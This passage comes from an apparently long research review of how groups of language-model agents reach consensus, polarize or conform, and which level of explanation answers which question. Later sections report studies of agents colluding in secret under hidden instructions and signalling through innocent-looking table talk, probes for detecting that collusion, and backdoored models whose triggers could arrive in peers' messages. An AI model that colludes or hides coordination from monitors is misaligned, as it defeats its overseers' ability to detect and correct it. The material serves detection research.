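- *Manager:* the agents report to a manager that sees no part of the flag. The manager announces a decision in each round, and its last one is the group's answer.

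In the first two protocols, accuracy is the share of agents that name the right country at the end. A game ends in consensus, correct or wrong, if at least 85% of the agents name the same country. Otherwise, it is polarized if two or more countries are each named by at least 25% of the agents, and fragmented if not.

Pavlova and Tanaka varied the group size under the pairwise protocol, using GPT-4o for every agent and playing about 40 games at each size. The ranges below show how the results change under 30 different choices of the two cutoffs:

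| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

Accuracy was highest with 16 agents. Small groups often agreed on the wrong country, which Pavlova and Tanaka call collective belief collapse. Large groups almost never did, but more than half of those with 128 agents split, typically between the true country and another plausible one. In one game with the French flag, a group of 4 agents lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

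The evidence is stronger for the change in the type of failure than for the peak. Correct consensus occurred in only about five fewer games with 128 agents than with 16, a difference that could easily be chance. But wrong consensus fell from at least ten games with 4 agents to none with 128. The definitions are also unlikely to explain the growth in polarization, because they make small groups more likely to count as polarized. In a group of four, a single dissenter is 25% of the group, which is enough for the game to count.

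### Which agent matters most?

To predict whose evidence matters most, Pavlova and Tanaka use a score they call *social circuit attribution*. It multiplies two numbers:

- the *gain*, which is how much more often the agent names the right country, on its own, when it has a better piece of the flag;
- the *reach*, which measures how soon information from the agent could get to each of the others, directly or through intermediaries.

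An agent's reach is calculated from the record of who spoke to whom. Each other agent contributes N/τ, where N is the size of the group and τ is the number of the first message by which the original agent's information could have reached it. The reach is the average of these contributions. In a group of eight, an agent that could first be reached by the fourth message contributes 2, and one that could first be reached by the sixteenth contributes 0.5.

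They tested the score by *agent patching*, which means replacing one agent's evidence while holding everything else fixed. The hidden flag was Germany's. Two of the eight agents already had pieces from which they always named Germany in ten solo trials, and the other six never did. The experimenters gave each agent in turn a piece that had produced the right answer in ten out of ten trials, and replayed the game with the same schedule of speakers and listeners. The results for the six agents that lacked good evidence were:

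| Agent patched | Score | Agents correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 of 8 |
| Agent 4 | 1.81 | 8 of 8 |
| Agent 7 | 1.19 | 7 of 8 |
| Agent 2 | 1.01 | 3 of 8 |
| Agent 6 | 0.64 | 3 of 8 |
| Agent 0 | 0.47 | 6 of 8 |
| Agent 3 | 0.46 | 3 of 8 |

Patching agent 4, which had the highest score, raised accuracy from 25% to 100%. The score also ranked the second most influential agent correctly, but it placed agent 0 fifth, although that agent had the third largest effect. Patching agent 2, 3 or 6 added only one correct answer, presumably the patched agent's own.

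Each row comes from a single game, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance. All six agents had the same gain, so their ranking tests only the reach. The reach measures when a message could arrive, not whether the listener believes it.

### The same share of patches, a smaller effect

Pavlova and Tanaka then patched one-eighth of the agents in groups of 8 to 128, with ten runs at each size. The average gain in accuracy after ten rounds fell from 40 percentage points with 8 agents to about 17 with 128.

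The agents' influence on one another fell more than these figures suggest. If every patched agent switches from a wrong answer to the right one, they account for 12.5 points of the gain at every group size. That leaves 27.5 points from other agents in groups of 8, but only about 4.5 in groups of 128. On that assumption, one patched agent persuaded about two others in a group of 8, while 16 patched agents together persuaded only about six others in a group of 128.

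Pavlova and Tanaka infer from this decline that belief in a large group is "a property of the population rather than of the agents in it". However, they showed only that patches have less effect in larger groups. They did not check whether their score still identifies the most influential agents in those groups, so it may still be possible to predict which patches matter.

### A theory of the population

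Their theory of large groups considers only two answers, the truth and one rival. It extends a copying model from *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), in which agents learn from one another's randomly sampled outputs. When GPT-4o agents in that study had to agree on "Dog" or "Cat", the winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. Flint and colleagues found the same shift from chance to bias as groups grew.

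The Flag Game theory adds private evidence. Each agent has decisive evidence for the truth, decisive evidence for the rival, or ambiguous evidence. Agents with decisive evidence never switch. An agent with ambiguous evidence listens to a randomly chosen speaker. If it hears the truth, it adopts the truth with probability *p*. If it hears the rival, it adopts the rival with probability 1 − *p*.

Let T, R and U be the shares of agents committed to the truth, committed to the rival and ambiguous, and let *x* be the share of ambiguous agents who currently favor the truth. Their average movement, or drift, is

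d*x*/d*t* = *p*T(1 − *x*) − (1 − *p*)R*x* + (2*p* − 1)U*x*(1 − *x*)

The first term covers ambiguous agents who favor the rival and hear from an agent committed to the truth. The second covers those who favor the truth and hear from an agent committed to the rival. The third comes from ambiguous agents copying one another, and it disappears if they accept both answers equally readily (*p* = 1/2). In that case, *x* settles at T/(T + R). If 20% of the group is committed to the truth and 10% to the rival, about two thirds of the ambiguous agents will favor the truth.

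Group size matters because small groups may lack one or both kinds of decisive evidence. If each agent has a given kind with probability *a*, the chance that nobody in a group of N has it is (1 − *a*)ᴺ. For *a* = 0.1, this is 66% with 4 agents, 19% with 16 and 0.1% with 64. Suppose that truth-deciding evidence has this probability and rival-deciding evidence a probability of 0.02:

| Agents | Neither kind present | Only truth-deciding | Only rival-deciding | Both |
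|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 32% | 6% | 2% |
| 16 | 13% | 59% | 6% | 22% |
| 64 | 0.03% | 27% | 0.1% | 72% |

The most likely column at each size corresponds to one of the theory's three regimes. In the *memetic-drift* regime, nobody has decisive evidence, and the agents copy one another until they agree, whether or not they are right. In the *wisdom-of-crowds* regime, some agents are committed to the truth and none to the rival, so all the agents eventually accept the truth. In the *polarization* regime, both camps are present and neither can convert the other, so the split lasts. But a very uneven split can still count as consensus.

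### How much does the theory explain?

The theory reproduces the shift from wrong consensus to polarization, but this is limited support because Pavlova and Tanaka chose two of its parameters so that it would agree qualitatively with the experiment. They assumed that 45% of the pieces of evidence are decisive and that ambiguous agents lean slightly toward the truth (*p* ≈ 0.57). They did measure how the evidence divides between the truth and its rival, by showing agents each piece 50 times and allowing only those two answers.

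With the parameters in one of their plots, where 35% of the decisive evidence favors the rival, the wisdom-of-crowds regime comes too early to explain the measured peak. A group of 16 has only a 6% chance of containing no agent committed to the rival, and the chance that only the truth has committed supporters is highest with three agents.

The theory also doesn't produce a peak in accuracy by itself. Under neutral copying, if truth-deciding evidence is more common than rival-deciding evidence, average accuracy never falls as groups grow. The predictions peak, at 32 agents, only when Pavlova and Tanaka average them over the evidence measured in each game. In their text, they attribute the peak to a lean toward the rival, but their plots use a lean toward the truth.

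That lean could make wrong consensus rarer even without decisive evidence. If a group without committed agents starts evenly split, the assumed lean gives it a 65% chance of agreeing on the truth with 4 agents, 92% with 16 and nearly 100% with 64. So the disappearance of wrong consensus does not show which process caused it.

Tests of single agents could help, because the theory's assumptions are about how individual agents respond. Pavlova and Tanaka gave one agent a piece of a flag and an invented memory of eight messages, and varied how many of the messages named a wrong country. When the piece fitted only one country, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 stuck with that country, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it more often as the number of contrary messages grew. Decisive evidence may therefore create committed agents in a group of GPT-4o agents but not in a group of Haiku agents.

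### Does the belief belong to the population?

The variables in the population theory count agents with different evidence, and its equation follows from how those agents respond to messages. If the theory is right, belief in a large group follows from the members and the protocol, so the shrinking effect of patches does not support claim (c), that belief in a large group does not follow from them.

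The population description also applies to small groups. Once we know how many agents are committed to each side, the number of ambiguous agents who favor the truth is lumpable in the theory, even in a group of four. But we can infer more about a particular group from the average when the group is large. Suppose a fifth of the agents are committed to each side and copying is neutral. On average, half of the ambiguous agents favor the truth, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points in a group of ten and 3 in a group of a thousand. We therefore usually need the history of messages to explain how a particular group of ten ended up, while the shares of committed agents are nearly enough for a group of a thousand.

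The theory also predicts that the effect of patching a fixed share of agents will level off above zero as the group grows. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) showed that when copying is neutral and both sides have committed agents, the long-run average opinion depends only on the ratio between the two camps. If each camp has 20% of the agents, average accuracy is 50%. Patching ambiguous agents equal to an eighth of the group raises the truth camp to 32.5% and accuracy to 32.5/52.5, or 62%. The gain is 12 points whether the group has 128 agents or 128,000.

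Small groups can gain more because some of them have no agents committed to the rival, so a patched agent can win over everyone. With neutral copying and the evidence probabilities from the plot, giving truth-deciding pieces to a random eighth of the agents adds about 10 points with 8 agents and 8 points with 128. That decline is much smaller than the fall from 40 to 17 that Pavlova and Tanaka measured. Their patching series used only the German flag, whose mix of evidence may be different, and larger groups may have had less room to improve. Patching several flags and measuring the evidence for each would show whether the theory can explain the decline.

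Under neutral copying, the number of other committed agents limits one agent's long-run influence, but the size of the group does not. With one committed agent on each side, Mobilia and colleagues found that every possible split of the other agents is equally likely in the long run, however many there are. A second committed agent on one side raises that side's average share from one half to two thirds, even in a group of a million. That shift would take hundreds of thousands of rounds, though, so it may not matter in practice. In the Flag Game theory, by contrast, individual influence shrinks as the group grows because larger groups contain more agents with decisive evidence.

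Patching a single agent can also have little effect because other agents supply the same evidence. Removing one agent at a time has the same problem. If ten agents all have decisive evidence for the truth, removing any one of them may change nothing, although removing all ten would change the outcome. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one role received no credit when agents were removed one at a time, but 3 of 14 points under a method that averages over many combinations of agents. Tracing individuals in large groups therefore requires patching sets of agents as well as single ones.

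### Other comparisons across group sizes

Some effects of group size arise inside each agent. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo (2024) studied groups in which agents see everyone's opinion. An agent chooses opinion A with probability ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)], where *m* is A's share minus opinion B's share and β measures the pull of the majority. A small lead becomes about β times as large at the next step, so it grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1. De Marzo found that β falls as groups grow, so that beyond a critical size they practically cannot agree.

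*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces this apparent law about populations to the perception of individual agents. Agents recognized a majority of 75% to 25% perfectly at every group size, but they became worse at detecting narrow majorities as the list of opinions grew longer. A tester could find this weakness by showing one agent lists of different lengths.

The critical size is not universal, however. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured three newer models in groups of 20 to 500. The pull of the majority stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink. Baumann and Starnini also found that an agent's response at one size doesn't carry over to others. They tried to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents by giving all of them the response of an agent with 155 contacts. The prediction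 was that posts would spread from the smallest starting groups if agents responded to the fraction of their contacts that had shared, but would barely spread if they responded to the number.

Committed minorities behave more regularly. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured what share of agents must insist on a new word to overturn an established one. This share varied with group size in small groups but settled at a constant value in large ones. A fixed share of agents therefore keeps its influence as a large group grows, even though each agent makes up less of that share.

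*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) compares explanations at two scales, using data on people rather than language models. It divides credit for the level of activity on a topic among 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky, and then among samples of 100. The 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit in the full data but 48% in samples drawn from the most visible users. Random samples of 100 did not exaggerate their role, so the exaggeration came mainly from how the researchers chose the users rather than from the small sample size. According to the paper, these shares of credit do not show what would have happened without those users.

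### Hubs can restore individual influence

All these theories of large groups assume that everyone is equally likely to hear from everyone else. A star network, in which many outer agents are connected only to one central agent, is the opposite extreme. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) shows that if a randomly chosen agent copies one of its contacts at each step, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of contacts. The central agent has as many contacts as all the others combined, so if it alone holds A, the group ends on A with probability 1/2, whether there are ten outer agents or a million.

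The result depends on who acts first. If instead a randomly chosen agent speaks and one of its contacts adopts its opinion, an outer agent overwrites the center's opinion at almost every step. With 100 outer agents, the center's chance of winning everyone over falls to about 1 in 10,000. An attribution score for a hub therefore has to account for who speaks, who listens and how often, as well as how many connections the hub has.

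Language-model policies show a similar effect of position. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the policy tables from the naming game on networks of 10,000 agents that had already agreed on a word. They measured what share of agents had to insist on the other word to overturn the convention in half the runs. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share was 3% if these agents were the best connected, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they were the least connected. The 3% is about 260 agents, but with Llama, between 1 and 32 agents were enough to overturn the less favored word in six of nine word pairs.

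Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a model in which agents repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions. They proved that societies approach the truth as they grow if and only if the most influential agent's influence shrinks toward zero. Size alone therefore does not make individuals unimportant, and a society in which one agent remains influential can stay wrong no matter how much evidence its members have.

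It is unclear how often real groups of agents have lasting hubs. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found none on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where the most influential accounts changed rapidly. Passaro and colleagues cite other work describing interactions there as highly hierarchical. Both can be true if Moltbook always has hubs but the accounts serving as hubs change from day to day. Pavlova and Tanaka themselves note that agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident built a message board that centralized their communication, and that intervening on individual agents is informative in such cases.

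## What can neuron-level accounts explain about a group?

Patching can show that one agent's evidence changed a group's outcome, but not what happened inside that agent or the agents it convinced. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's outputs by its internal computations. Researchers look for features in the activations and trace circuits, which are sets of neurons or features that together carry out a step of the computation. A circuit might lead from "Sagrada Familia" to "Spain" and from there to "Madrid". Researchers test such an account by intervening, for example by switching off a neuron and checking whether the output changes as expected.

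Several results from 2026 challenge the view that single neurons are too tangled to study. Many researchers held this view because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, so they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into cleaner features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that researchers do not yet understand about 2–4%. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

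In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. This shared output connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

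An explanation made of readable neurons can still be very long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons at each layer of one model, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in error. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. For each word or piece of a word, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

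### Explaining a model and explaining a system

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that understanding every neuron would be enough to understand a group of agents. It distinguishes a *model*, which turns text into probabilities for the next word, from a *system*, which is software that uses a model to do something. Even a model combined with a rule for picking one word from its probabilities is a system. Mechanistic interpretability, as the paper defines it, explains models, but "only systems behave". The paper adds that groups of agents may have emergent properties, as flocks and markets do, that an analysis of individual agents does not explain well.

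By this definition, a single agent is already a system, so the gap between the two kinds of explanation exists even without a group. A group adds the protocol, which is often a short program that anyone can read. Someone who understood every neuron and had the protocol could in principle derive everything the group does.

Much of that knowledge would still be irrelevant to questions about the group. In the naming game, for example, large groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the same word in every run, while small groups did not. The neurons are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference, which comes from group size.

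### The screening-off argument

One fact *screens off* another if, once we know the first, knowing the second doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. A falling barometer helps us predict a storm, but not if we already know the air pressure. Similarly, an agent's policy screens off its neurons when we predict the group's behavior.

To see why, let a group's history be a sequence of outputs *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ. Before each output, the protocol uses the earlier ones to build a context *c* for the next agent. If π is the policy that all the agents share, then

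P(history) = π(*o*₁ | *c*₁) × π(*o*₂ | *c*₂) × … × π(*o*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

If the protocol chooses speakers at random, the formula also includes the probabilities of those choices as factors. It has no term for neurons, so two models with the same policy give every possible history the same probability. Their groups therefore have the same chance of reaching consensus, splitting or settling on a particular word.

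Consider again an agent that says A when exactly one of its two neighbors did. Write 1 for A and 0 for B, let *x* and *y* be the neighbors' answers, and let each neuron output either its input or zero, whichever is larger. Two small networks can compute the agent's answer:

- The first has neurons with inputs *x* + *y* and *x* + *y* − 1, and subtracts twice the second neuron's output from the first's.
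- The second has neurons with inputs *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*, and adds their outputs.

Both networks output 1 when the neighbors differ and 0 otherwise. The first network counts how many neighbors say A, while each neuron in the second detects when a particular neighbor is the only one saying A. An interpretability researcher would rightly describe the networks differently, but nobody could tell from a group's behavior which one its agents used. This is an example of multiple realization, in which different lower-level mechanisms implement the same higher-level kind, here a policy.

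Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviorally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A complete policy table is perfectly faithful behaviorally but doesn't describe the steps. Behavioral faithfulness is enough to predict where this group will end up.

Real models never have exactly the same policy, but the argument still holds approximately over short runs if the differences are small. Suppose that in every context two policies differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any set of outputs. After T outputs, the probabilities of any group outcome then differ by at most T × ε. If ε = 0.001 and ten agents each speak 20 times, there are 200 outputs and the probabilities differ by at most 0.2. After 1,000 outputs the bound reaches 1, so it no longer restricts how much the probabilities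 can differ.

The naming-game study, which replaced models with probability tables, supports the argument in one setting. The argument rests on logic, so the study's contribution was to show that researchers can measure a policy accurately enough to use it.

However, the argument holds only if agents influence one another solely through what the policy counts as outputs. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) cites systems in which agents exchange internal activations instead of text, and a policy that covers only text would miss that influence. The networks must also stay fixed. If agents keep training on one another's messages, two models with the same policy today may learn different things from the same conversation.

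Neurons also matter again when someone tampers with them. Suppose we switch off the second neuron in each of the small networks above and count any positive output as A. The first network now outputs A if at least one neighbor did, while the second outputs A only if neighbor *x* did and neighbor *y* did not.

*Conversable Complexity* compares agents to cells, whose enormous internal complexity can be left out of a description of the whole organism. Screening off justifies this comparison only for someone who has each agent's policy, which makes the agent's internal details redundant for predicting the group's behavior.

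### When nobody can write down the policy

Testers can't record an agent's response to every possible open-ended conversation, so they have only a sample of its responses. Two models can respond identically in every test and still respond differently to a message that arises only in a group. Examining their neurons may reveal the difference.

The clearest case is models with *backdoors*, which behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the text, so ordinary tests miss the problem unless they happen to include the trigger. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They used the comparison to build methods that find the trained behavior from the weights, and they report that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors. In a group, the trigger could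 arrive in another agent's message. How often that happens also depends on what the other agents write, so knowing about the backdoor would not be enough to determine it.

To find out how a model responds in a single context, it is quicker to run the model than to study its neurons. A neuron-level account saves work only if it covers a class of contexts, such as every message that claims to come from an expert. It then has to predict responses that researchers didn't use to build it, and they can check some of these predictions by running the model.

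### What happens when an agent gives in

Agents often abandon a correct answer when everyone else gives a wrong one, and we can learn how often from their policy. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) studied this behavior, which is named after the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people. Researchers asked models to choose between two words, then told them that several other participants had all picked the word the model chose less often. Conformity grew with the number of other participants up to five and changed little between five and ten. Simulating a group requires this kind of response curve, but not an explanation of what produces it.

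In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the activations of agents that gave in to their peers' wrong answers. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" An agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without mentioning any country. Ni and Zou checked whether the agent's activations just before the second answer still represented Spain.

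They used the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words. It uses the average effect, across many texts, of small changes at a middle layer on the final layer, where the network scores possible words. The lens then ranks the words that the model is inclined to produce at that point. The table shows how much more often the original premise ranked among the top 100 words than an unrelated premise did, so 0.85 means 85 percentage points more often.

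| Model | Agents that gave in | Original premise, earlier answer visible | Original premise, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that agents from all four models still represented the original premise as they stated the majority's answer, even when their own earlier answer was hidden. This rules out the explanation that they merely worked backward from that earlier answer. The two columns are hard to compare, though, because hiding the answer also changed which agents gave in. For Qwen3.5-4B, the share that gave in rose from 8% to 89%, so the 0.85 comes from only about 50 agents.

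The evidence does not establish that these agents secretly believed their first answer, because the question was still in their input and a network may work out "Spain" from it automatically. Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind the peers' answer. Ni and Zou therefore call the premise "represented" rather than believed. Strengthening the representation of the original premise brought agents back to their first answer only in the two Qwen models, so it is unclear whether the premise plays the same role in the other models.

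The result nevertheless suggests that two groups may agree equally often in public while the agents in one retain more of what they would need to dissent. Counting answers would miss this difference. If it affects later behavior, it must also show up in the policy. Testers could take an agent that gave in to its peers and, with their messages still in its context, ask it which country the Sagrada Familia is in. The activation readings give testers a reason to ask this question.

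Batra and colleagues studied at what point agents change their answers in debates among three copies of a model. They interrupted agents that had read the others' messages but not yet written any reasoning, and made them answer immediately. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, this forced answer already matched the new one in 65% of cases. The figure was 22% when agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's messages. For Llama the figures were 52% and 35%, and for Gemma 49% and 13%. Much of the reasoning that agents wrote after reading their peers' messages therefore seems to have elaborated on a choice they had already made.

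This experiment needs the model's output probabilities but not its neurons, since an interruption is just another context. Batra and colleagues did examine the networks' internals to find how messages influence an agent. They blocked *attention*, the mechanism that lets a network use earlier text when it processes later text. This removed practically all the peers' measured influence in Llama and Gemma, but about a fifth remained in Qwen, which also carries information forward through layers of another kind. Conformity can thus depend on different mechanisms in different models. Someone who knew only the policies could not discover this, but would not need it to forecast the debate.

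### Finding hidden coordination

Agents' internals may be most useful when agents hide information. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a property from a network's activations. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had private instructions to work against the committee's task, then combined the agents' probe scores into a score for the whole group.

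The best way to combine the scores depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signs are. Ten agents could form 1,013 different colluding groups of two or more. The highest single score may reveal a few agents with strong signs, while many agents with weak signs may stand out only when their scores are added. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and none of theirs was best on every task.

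A method's score is the chance that it ranks a run with collusion above one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a blackjack task, one agent signaled the card count to another through innocent-looking table talk. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on this task. Claude Sonnet, given only the transcripts and a few examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

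Probes need labeled examples of collusion. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) avoids this need by comparing agents with one another. It uses the Jacobian lens to read the concepts active in each of four agents, two of which were colluding. For every pair, it measures how strongly the two agents share a concept and subtracts their average overlap with the other agents. If all four agents represent a budget, every pair scores zero for that concept. If only two represent concealment, that pair scores 1.

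With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluders represented misrepresentation, concealment or remorse just before replying, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. In 35 of 50 colluding runs, the guilty pair shared such a concept that neither honest agent had. Some pair did so in only 4 of 50 honest runs. For detection in general, Molinari and Bettineschi used all the concepts that a pair shared, not only suspicious ones, and compared the results with those of Rose and colleagues' probes. The figures are averages over four models:

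| Task | Trained probes | Comparison of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Committee discussions | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Blackjack signals | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Other tasks with different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

The comparison of pairs does little better than guessing in the last row. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but these tasks include a developer working with three reviewers, who naturally share concerns that the developer does not. Each agent also provided only one observation. Even when the method works, it cannot identify which of the two pairs in a group of four is guilty, because each differs from the other by the same amount.

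These results are consistent with the screening-off argument. A network's weights and context determine its activations, so the activations add no further information. But reading them helps a monitor who cannot see the whole context or cannot tell what it means. The colluders in these experiments had private instructions, and anyone who could read those could have caught them more easily.

Collusion that arises without instructions is therefore a more important test. In one such environment, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. Rose and colleagues found that probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partially to settings like this one.

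The comparison of pairs also makes the distinction between neuron level and group level less clear, because its score is computed from activations but describes a pair of agents. Neuron-level data can therefore provide group-level variables that a transcript does not show.

### Parts and wholes inside one agent

Each agent in a group also has parts of its own. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied information decomposition to these parts, which were attention heads in most of their models. They recorded how strongly each head was active as the model generated 100 tokens, then calculated synergy and redundancy over time for every pair of heads. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those near the input and output were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle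 layers a *synergistic core* and compare it to a similar pattern in the human brain.

The pattern was absent at the start of one model's training and formed gradually, so it does not come from the network's architecture alone. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. In a small model, reinforcement learning on only half the heads worked best when that half was the synergistic one. With supervised training, the choice of half made no significant difference.

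The noise experiment is better evidence than the synergy scores. As Riedl and Rosas point out, the method covers only pairs of heads, so it cannot detect information that three or more heads carry jointly. It also uses the smaller-of-two rule for redundancy, which can indicate synergy between parts that never interact. The strength of a head's activity also leaves out what the head contributes.

Synergy inside agents does not imply synergy between them, so each level has to be assessed separately. Ten copies of a model with a strong synergistic core may all repeat the same word, which makes their answers purely redundant. Conversely, the small exclusive-or networks above have only two neurons each, but each network's answer depends jointly on its neighbors.

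### Which level answers which question

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Where will this group probably end up? | Policy and protocol |
| Why does a large group settle on one word more reliably than a small one? | Population |
| Why did this run end on A and another on B? | History of messages |
| Why do two models' groups favor different words under the same protocol? | Policies, then neurons for why the policies differ |
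| Does an agent have a hidden response that tests have missed? | Neurons and features, then targeted tests |
| Does an agent that gave in still represent its original premise? | Neurons and features |
| Are two agents coordinating in secret? | Messages and private contexts if available, and activations compared across agents |
| What would the group do if someone switched off a neuron? | Neurons for the new policy, then policy and protocol |

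## Which interventions change what a group does?

People who run groups of agents can change the agents through training or prompts, change the mix by adding or replacing members, or change the interaction protocol, for example by hiding some messages or limiting who may address whom. These changes are easier to make than switching off neurons, which people running such groups rarely do. A useful account of the whole group should let them predict which of these changes will affect its behavior.

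The small naming game from earlier shows how it can. Large groups there end on B even if agents choose A first with probability 0.7, because after a mismatch they switch more readily from A (probability 0.7) than from B (0.5). That difference is the proportional cause in Yablo's sense. Calculations like the earlier one give the effect of several possible changes:

| Change | What a very large group eventually does |
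|---|---|
| None | Ends on B |
| Agents: first choice is A with probability 0.9 | Ends on B |
| Agents: both switching probabilities are 0.6 | Ends on A with probability 0.7 |
| Mix: half the agents have the two switching probabilities reversed | Stays split about evenly |
| Protocol: a program settles each mismatch by coin flip and records the winning word in both memories as a match | Ends on A with probability 0.7 |

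Retraining the agents' first choice doesn't change what the group does, although testing agents individually would suggest starting there. Mixing agents with opposite leanings removes the group's bias but also prevents agreement, because whichever word becomes rare starts to spread. The coin flip removes the group's bias toward B without changing any agent, but the first choices, which made no difference before, then determine how likely the group is to settle on each word.

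### Growing a pattern to explain it

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that explanations of group behavior should focus on the interactions between agents. Their reason is that designers choose the protocol for these interactions, so if a harmful pattern depends on the protocol, designers can prevent it by choosing a different one.

They set three conditions for a good explanation:

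- *Descriptive adequacy:* the stated local rules generate the pattern.
- *Explanatory adequacy:* the explanation identifies the process that produces the pattern, instead of assuming the pattern or merely fitting the result.
- *Observational adequacy:* evidence from real systems supports that process.

The research program has five stages. Researchers pick a risk, such as collusion, and propose local rules that might produce it. They simulate agents under those rules and vary the details to see when the pattern appears. They then test remedies in the same simulation and finally compare the results with data from deployed systems.

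The program takes a rule from Joshua Epstein, who used simulations to study human societies, that nobody has explained how a pattern emerges unless someone has grown it in simulation. Taken literally, this is too strict, because the balancing argument explained why the copying model ends on A with probability 0.3 without a simulation. The rule is easier to defend if "growing" includes any derivation from the local rules.

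A more serious objection is that reproducing a pattern in a simulation shows only that one mechanism can produce it. Ten agents may all say "A" because they copied one another or because each prefers "A". A simulation of either process ends in agreement, but cutting off communication would prevent agreement only if the agents were copying one another. Someone who simulated the wrong process would therefore choose the wrong remedy. The condition of observational adequacy addresses this objection in principle, but it depends on the last of the five stages, which is the hardest to carry out.

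### Likes and position in a news feed

Pierucci and colleagues illustrate their method with an experiment on *herding*, in which agents converge on the same items because of what other agents do. They summarize the experiment from an unpublished manuscript. Agents without memory browsed a feed of 48 items and decided which to endorse. The researchers shuffled the feed before each visit, which separated an item's position from its popularity. Depending on the condition, they hid the likes, showed likes accumulated from earlier visits, or showed likes they had set themselves.

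An item's position in the feed affected agents' choices much more than its likes did. Agents chose almost exclusively from the first few of the 48 positions, however popular the items far down the feed appeared. Within that small set, they were more likely to endorse an item that had any likes, but additional likes had no systematic effect. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that an attacker who controlled the ranking could direct the attention of a whole population.

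This finding describes how single agents respond, which does not by itself show that a group will herd. Suppose each agent endorses an item from the first three positions of a freshly shuffled feed. Every item has the same 1 in 16 chance of landing in those positions, so position alone spreads endorsements evenly. Position produces herding only if agents see the same order or if the feed moves popular items up. The effect of likes is also self-limiting, because likes no longer favor any item once every item has at least one.

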